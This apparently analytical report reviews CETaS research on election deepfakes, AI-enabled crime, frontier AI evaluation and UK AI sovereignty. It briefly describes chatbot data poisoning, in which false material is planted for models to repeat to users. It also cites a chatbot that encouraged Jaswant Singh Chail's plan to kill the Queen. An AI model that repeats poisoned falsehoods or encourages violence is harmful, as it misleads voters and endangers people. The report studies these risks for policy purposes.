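Ministers have been less willing to change the law. They rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians because there is no reliable way to tell what is real, Mortimer (2026) reported on 1 December in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*. CETaS had been wary of broad bans because of their effect on free speech. The difficulty ministers cited is also a problem for any measure that depends on detection, including the Commission's alerts. It is less of a problem for provenance records, which can identify genuine material.

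A cross-government Election Cell is to respond to disinformation during campaigns, but it is not the public warning system CETaS proposed. In May 2026 Phoebe Arnold of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, still cited Canada's protocol as a foreign example. She told MPs that two departments would neither confirm nor deny which bodies made decisions about disinformation.

Marianna Spring, a BBC correspondent who investigates social media, told the same committee that several platforms had relaxed their safeguards since 2024. Meta had also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders see what people were sharing. Stockwell was still asking platforms to label the origin of content when users upload it.

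### Scams, chatbots and the 2026 votes

In November 2025 CETaS updated its account of the threat with *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025), which examines the misuse of AI for financial scams during elections, attempts to reduce turnout, and more sophisticated fakes that are harder to debunk. The article also covers data poisoning, in which someone plants false material where a chatbot will absorb it and repeat it to users. Because the article is an expert analysis, it is more useful for identifying new methods than for measuring them.

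In a turnout attack during Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she had withdrawn and that the election had been cancelled. Connolly still won, and nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the video. The Electoral Commission's chief executive said a similar video in Britain would "move a significant amount of votes", but the Irish result does not demonstrate that.

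Chatbots can mislead voters even when nobody has attacked them. According to Local Government Lawyer, the think tank Demos tested five AI services on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election and found errors including a wrong polling date, an invented candidate and made-up scandals. These look like ordinary mistakes, and outsiders would struggle to tell them from the results of poisoning.

Two findings about the volume of fakes in 2026 appear contradictory but can both be true. When an MP asked whether the problem had grown since 2024, Stockwell cited the Electoral Commission's pilot, which had found 10 concerning examples in 900,000 posts. *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) reported a Demos poll of more than 2,000 voters, in which 30% said they had seen AI-generated content about a candidate or politician before the May local elections.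 One popular video can reach millions of people, and the poll's question also covered AI content that deceived nobody. For the same reason, it would be misleading to report a rise from 6% in 2024 to 30% in 2026.

According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated material now makes up nearly a quarter of what the charity checks. That suggests real growth, but fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, so the figure does not measure AI's share of all falsehoods online.

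Some operations avoid going viral. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false stories for small and medium-sized news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the case alongside tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, in which chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracies but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. OpenAI found the Iranian operation because it could see how the operatives used its product, which researchers who monitor public posts cannot do.

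### AI-enabled crime

AI misuse in serious crime is similarly hard to count, although the victims and losses are easier to see. On 31 March 2025, CETaS published *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025), a study led by Joe Burton of Lancaster University. It concentrates on financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. Criminals can use AI to automate their work and do far more of it, improve existing types of crime, and exploit victims' psychological weaknesses.

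*AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* describes real cases discussed at a workshop that CETaS co-hosted that month. Fraudsters had used deepfake video to impersonate people and obtain bank transfers. Romance scammers had used multilingual chatbots to manage several victims at once, and offenders had adapted image generators to produce child sexual abuse imagery. Some cases involved losses of tens of millions of pounds or thousands of criminal images.

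Burton cautiously concludes that criminal use of AI "remains at an early stage", but that widespread evidence is emerging that it is accelerating substantially. Some coverage was less careful. Decision Marketing's *Alan Turing Institute calls for new AI Crime Taskforce* reported that financial crime, phishing and romance scams had "rocketed in recent months". Individual cases can prove that criminals use AI and that the damage can be severe, but measuring growth requires consistent records. These are hard to keep because a victim of a romance scam may never learn whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages.

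CETaS's main proposal to address this gap is an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Cyber Crime Unit of the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the fight against serious and organised crime. The Home Office would fund the taskforce, which would act as a single point of contact, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025). It would collect data from across UK law enforcement to monitor and log how criminal groups use AI. CETaS also wants police to use AI against AI-enabled crime.

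The data collection looks like the strongest part of the plan, because without it CETaS and the police can't tell which offences are growing fastest or whether a countermeasure works. If police used AI more, they would need the same assurance as in intelligence work, because a wrong match could make an innocent person a suspect. According to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning*, the NCA promised to "closely examine" the recommendations, but this did not commit it to the taskforce or the data collection.

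## Evaluating frontier AI and preparing for loss of access

To judge how dangerous an AI model is, an evaluator has to ask what people can do with it that they could not do without it. A chatbot that can explain how to commit a crime adds little to the threat if the criminal could have found the same explanation with a search engine. CETaS studied this question in 2023 and 2024, when the best models were much weaker than today's. More recently, it has also studied the risk of Britain losing access to models it has come to depend on.

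### What generative AI adds to a threat

*The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023), CETaS's report on the technology's security risks, drew on expert interviews and a workshop about terrorism. The researchers sorted deliberate misuse into threats to political, digital and physical security, and expected AI mostly to make existing crimes faster and more common. They also thought attackers would benefit sooner than defenders, because a criminal can tolerate a tool that often fails, while an intelligence agency usually can't.

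Interviewees agreed most clearly about fraud. Scammers used to choose between sending many crude messages and writing a few convincing ones, but language models were starting to let them send many convincing ones. In cybersecurity, the researchers expected AI to help less skilled attackers, but were unsure whether it would produce attacks that even the best hackers had not thought of. Interviewees mentioned disinformation more than any other risk. One government interviewee pointed out that AI helps write false stories but not distribute them, which fits the role that influential human accounts later played in the 2024 elections.

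The researchers were more sceptical about physical attacks. In one experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students with no scientific training used chatbots to gather information relevant to causing a pandemic, and made worrying progress within an hour. But Janjeva and colleagues argued that an unskilled attacker may not know what to ask or whether the answer is right, and would still need practical laboratory skills.

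They also doubted that chatbots would soon replace the trusted person who usually starts someone's radicalisation. Their main counterexample was Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow after exchanging more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot that encouraged his plan to kill the Queen. Nobody knows whether Chail would have acted without the chatbot.

Many interviewees worried more about careless use than about these attackers. An organisation afraid of falling behind might put an unreliable model into a power station's control system, or officials might trust a tool that nobody had checked. The researchers compared this with the Post Office scandal, in which more than 700 postmasters were prosecuted over non-existent losses reported by faulty accounting software. The comparison is apt because the software was not especially powerful. The harm came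 from the Post Office's refusal to doubt it, which testing the software alone would not have revealed.

The researchers therefore wanted evaluators to look beyond the model, using a three-layer framework that Laura Weidinger and colleagues had recently proposed. The 2023 report applies this framework to political disinformation. Evaluators first test what the model can produce, for instance by asking it to rewrite a news article to support a different viewpoint. They then study both the operators using the model and the audience those operators want to deceive. Finally, they examine the wider setting, which would include how quickly platforms remove false accounts and how much voters trust the press.

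According to CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks*, 85.6% of evaluations focus on what models can do, 5.3% on how people interact with them and 9.1% on their effects on society. This imbalance is understandable, because a laboratory can repeat a test of a model thousands of times, while a study of human behaviour is slow and expensive. But as a result, evaluators may not be measuring the most important part of a risk as well as they measure other parts.

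### Forecasting when risk would jump

CETaS developed the idea in July 2024 with *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities* (Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues, 2024), which covers malicious code, radicalisation, and weapon instruction and attack planning. The researchers combined government practitioners' views with published work to forecast "inflection points", where the risk to society could rise sharply. They considered technical progress, malicious actors' readiness to adopt AI, and the conditions in which those actors operate.

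An invented example shows why readiness matters. Suppose 50 criminal groups can already carry out a complicated fraud, and another 1,000 want to but lack the skill. A new model makes the fraud possible for all of them. If only 2% of the 1,000 adopt it, because the rest distrust it or are content with their present methods, the number of capable groups rises from 50 to 70. If somebody then sells a simple version and adoption rises to 40%, the number reaches 450. The model's capabilities haven't changed, so an evaluator who tested only those would miss the increase.

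This approach gives police and intelligence agencies useful signs to watch for, such as criminals recommending a tool to each other. It is weaker as a way to forecast. Test scores track technical progress, but criminals hide what they use, so an agency may notice widespread adoption only after the harm has begun. A predicted inflection point is also hard to disprove unless the forecaster says in advance what would count as reaching it.

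### What later testing found

The government announced the creation of AISI while CETaS was finishing its 2023 report, and AISI can test some of the report's predictions directly. CETaS relies mostly on interviews and published work, whereas AISI's staff run experiments on the models themselves, sometimes before release. AISI is therefore the better source on whether a model can do something dangerous, while CETaS's methods are better suited to studying who would use that capability and what government should do.

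Of CETaS's 2023 judgements, its caution about AI's ability to do skilled work now looks the least accurate. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI found that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It had also tested a model that could complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. CETaS had expected AI to help novices in particular, but these results suggest that it can also do some of the work of experts.

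The practical barrier to biological weapons also looks lower than it did. AISI found that non-experts with access to AI were much more likely to write a workable laboratory procedure than those with only the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts for governments, noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. CETaS's reassurance about the difficulty of laboratory work now deserves less weight, although this evidence does not prove that a novice could build a weapon.

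CETaS's caution has held up better on terrorism. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient and accessible, but finds only limited evidence that it significantly improves terrorists' ability to carry out attacks. The 2024 paper would lead one to expect this contrast with AISI's results, because a capability can exist for some time before dangerous people use it effectively, though that delay may not last.

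AISI's advantage depends on access, which it cannot compel. According to Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, the *Financial Times* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had not offered AISI its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The think tank IPPR states in *Locked in* that the US government had asked American companies to hold back new models from the institute. If that continues, British officials may have to judge the most capable systems partly from what their makers choose to publish. CETaS's kind of analysis would then be easier to do than AISI's, but would also have less evidence to draw on.

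### Protecting research and anticipating the next advance

In April 2025 CETaS also published proposals for protecting British AI research from espionage by hostile states. Research is hard to keep secret at universities because researchers advance their careers by publishing, and many rely on foreign colleagues and funding. A hostile state may therefore obtain sensitive research through an ordinary partnership, without hacking. CETaS wanted the government to give universities regular guidance on which foreign institutions were risky partners, and to require new AI researchers to complete security training before they could receive grants.

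The guidance seems more valuable than the training. A single university can't easily find out whether a foreign laboratory works for an army, whereas the security services may already know. Training costs little, but a trained researcher still has to choose between a doubtful partner and no funding. Besides requiring time for checks, tighter controls could drive away the foreign researchers British AI depends on.

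A year later, in a report of 30 April 2026, CETaS identified 15 emerging approaches to building AI, including new model designs, training methods and hardware. According to *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026), the researchers assessed how each might improve the performance, reliability, adaptability and originality of AI systems. They concluded that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce future advances. They expected more from combining techniques, especially in post-training (further training after a model has learned from a large body of data), the use of software tools and the design of whole systems.

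AI has kept improving quickly since April, but this does little to test the conclusion. The leading companies have been using more computing power and better techniques at the same time, and they don't publish enough for outsiders to separate the effects. CETaS also expects access to large-scale computing to remain a major difference between countries, so its view is compatible with almost any mixture of causes. A stronger test would be whether a developer with far less computing power could match the leaders by combining methods well. The researchers' expectation that AI would speed up AI research could count for or against the conclusion, since automated researchers could explore more of the 15 approaches but would need a great deal of computing power to do it.

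CETaS recommended a permanent multidisciplinary team to assess new forms of AI for national security. The team's work would partly overlap with AISI's, but AISI mostly tests existing models, whereas the team would look for approaches that could overtake them. CETaS also recommended secure facilities for testing advanced systems, shared access to experimental hardware and faster adoption in the public sector, though a drawback of faster adoption became obvious six weeks later.

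### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was disabling its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. The US government had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals on national security grounds, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026) reports that the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The US government later lifted the block.

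The order covered only two models from one company, far from a general loss of American AI. But it showed that a close ally would not get special treatment. It also showed that such measures can be crude, since even American users lost the models. The House of Commons science committee later warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for technology, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026).

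CETaS published a paper on AI sovereignty in September 2026 and a roadmap on 18 November. AI sovereignty means a country's ability to keep using and controlling the AI it depends on, whatever foreign suppliers or governments do. The roadmap proposes a medium-sized British open-weight model, with a first version in late 2027. Developers of an open-weight model publish its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and nobody can switch all the copies off. CETaS also wants critical sectors to have two AI suppliers and a tested fallback hosted in the UK, and proposes a label for key firms.

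### One public service loses its model

An example makes the proposals easier to judge. A hypothetical benefits agency receives 40,000 letters each working day and uses an American model to find the 800 or so that are urgent, such as a letter from someone who has run out of money for food. The agency has 400 staff who could each sort 50 letters a day themselves. The model stops working one Friday evening.

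Without a replacement, staff can read 20,000 letters a day and another 20,000 go unread. After ten working days the backlog is 200,000, and a new letter waits ten working days before someone opens it.

A second supplier solves the problem if the order affects only one company, as it did in June. The agency must already have a contract and have adapted its software, because every other customer will be trying to switch at the same time. But if both suppliers are American, a broader order could stop both, so a second supplier adds the most protection when it comes from another country.

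Now suppose the agency has an open-weight model running in a British data centre. It is less capable and runs on limited hardware, so it can sort only 30,000 letters a day. Staff read the other 10,000, and no backlog forms. The fallback misses 8% of urgent letters, compared with 2% for the American model. Of the 600 urgent letters it sorts each day, it therefore misses 48 instead of 12. Staff still have time to check another 10,000 letters that the fallback has sorted, and they should find many of the 48 if they choose those it sorted with the least confidence.

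All of this depends on testing the fallback. Instructions written for one model often work badly on another, and an agency that has never tried its fallback may discover only after losing access that it can process just 5,000 letters. A drill would reveal that in advance. Managers would also learn how many staff they need to keep who can do the work by hand, which they may otherwise forget as they automate more of it.

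The label for key firms would not help the agency that weekend. It is more relevant to a slower loss of control, such as a foreign bid for the British company that runs the fallback. Ministers can already block such a purchase under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, so the label would need to bring another benefit, like public contracts or computing time.

### Cost, quality and who should build it

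The agency could set up its fallback now, using an existing open-weight model. Since 2023, for example, the French company Mistral has published models that others may use commercially. The strongest part of the roadmap therefore doesn't depend on the British model, and delaying it until late 2027 would be a mistake. A British model would add knowledge of its training data and a domestic team that could correct and update it. Those advantages matter most in defence and intelligence, where a hidden flaw in a foreign model could be as damaging as losing access to it.

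Openness also has a drawback, because hostile states could download the British model as easily as a hospital could. This is in tension with CETaS's advice on espionage, although a well-funded adversary would probably learn little from a medium-sized model.

Quality is a larger concern. The first version will compete with the frontier models of late 2027 rather than today's, and it will fall behind unless someone keeps paying for new versions. The gap may be tolerable for sorting letters, where staff can check uncertain cases. It would be much more serious in cyber defence if attackers still had access to better models than defenders. If CETaS is right that combining techniques can make up for some lack of scale, a smaller model with good tools may be enough for many jobs, but each service would have to test this.

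Estimates of how much money sovereignty requires differ widely. The government has a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, and its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to invest in and support British companies (UK government, *AI Opportunities Action Plan One Year On*). Technology executives have asked for £20 billion (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). These sums would pay for different things, and executives who might receive the money have a reason to ask for a lot. A medium-sized model should cost far less to train than a frontier one, but hardware that stands idle until an emergency is expensive. Public services could reduce the waste by using the fallback system for routine work every day, which would also test it regularly.

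Few people in this debate think Britain can make everything itself, and *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, argues against trying (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026). But in October 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, whose 2013 letter led to the Turing's creation, warned that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" and urged the government to develop an AI sovereignty plan (Daws, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, 2026). CETaS's roadmap falls between these positions, since it accepts continued use of foreign models but aims to help Britain cope if it loses them.

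The Turing would also have competition. Days before the American order, the British company Cosine announced Lumen Sovereign, a model it plans to train on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Its partners include BT, HSBC and the defence company BAE (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*). The government is separately funding computing time for open-source developers (Saran, 2026, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*). Having two British models could protect users if either failed, but splitting a small supply of engineers and computing power between them could leave neither good enough.

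CETaS's roadmap gives its parent institute, the Turing, a central technical role. The Turing has a reasonable case for the role because it is a national charity with defence partners and no shareholders who might sell it abroad. But CETaS is recommending work that would bring the institute money and a purpose while its funder is pressing it to prove its value. The government could address this conflict of interest by letting Cosine, universities and others compete for the role, and by asking AISI to test the resulting models against existing open-weight ones before any public service relies on them.
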